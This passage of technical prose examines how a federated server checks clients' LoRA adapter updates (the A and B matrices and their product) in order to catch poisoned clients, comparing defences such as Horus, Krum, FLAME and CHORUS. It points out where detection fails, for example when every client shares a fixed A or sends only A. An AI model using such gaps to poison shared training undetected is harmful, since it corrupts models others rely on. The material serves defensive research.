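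Checking A and B separately can also make honest clients with identical updates look different. Suppose one client has B = (2, 4)ᵀ and A = (1, 1), and another has B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (2, 2). The product BA is the same for both, with rows (2, 2) and (4, 4), but the entries in the second client's A are twice as large.

Averaging has a similar problem. *FedMomentum* (2026) points out that multiplying the averages of A and B does not give the average of the products. For example, if A and B are single numbers, one client might have A = 1 and B = 2, and another A = 3 and B = 4. Their products are 2 and 12, which average 7, but the averages of A and B are 2 and 3, which multiply to 6. So a server that checks each client's product and then averages A and B separately does not apply exactly what it checked.

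Writing out the product takes a lot of space. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and rank 8, BA has 256 times as many numbers as A and B together. But a server that needs only lengths, distances and cosines can avoid this, because

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

The left side is the numerator of the cosine between the two products, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the two honest clients above, the formula gives 10 × 4 = 40, which is also the squared length of each product, so their cosine is 1. The matrices in the inner brackets are 8 × 8, so in the larger layer the formula takes about half a million multiplications per pair of clients, compared with 285 million for writing out both products and comparing them. A server could use the formula to run Krum or FLAME on the products, even when clients have different ranks.

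The formula does not work if the layers have different widths, because B₁ᵀB₂ exists only when both layers have the same number of outputs, and A₂A₁ᵀ only when both have the same number of inputs. The server could pad the matrices, but padding causes problems for honest clients. It could also apply the Horus score to the singular values of BA, which it can calculate with little compute for any width. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it might bring back the instability that was the reason for leaving B out of Horus.

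Some training methods change which matrices the server can usefully check. According to *FedLoVA* (2026), clients in FFA-LoRA all keep the same fixed A and train only B. Averaging B is then the same as averaging the products, and checking B covers everything a client can change. But Horus could not detect poisoned clients in this setting, because every client's A is identical, and *FedLoVA* warns that fixing A can keep the model from reaching the best solution. In FedSA-LoRA, clients train both matrices but send only A, so the server cannot check the product.

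CHORUS runs the adapted model, which tests A and B together without comparing any matrices. This is practical for language models because every inspector has the common base model. In Horus, each client keeps its frozen network private, so the server cannot run the adapter unless the client also shares that network.
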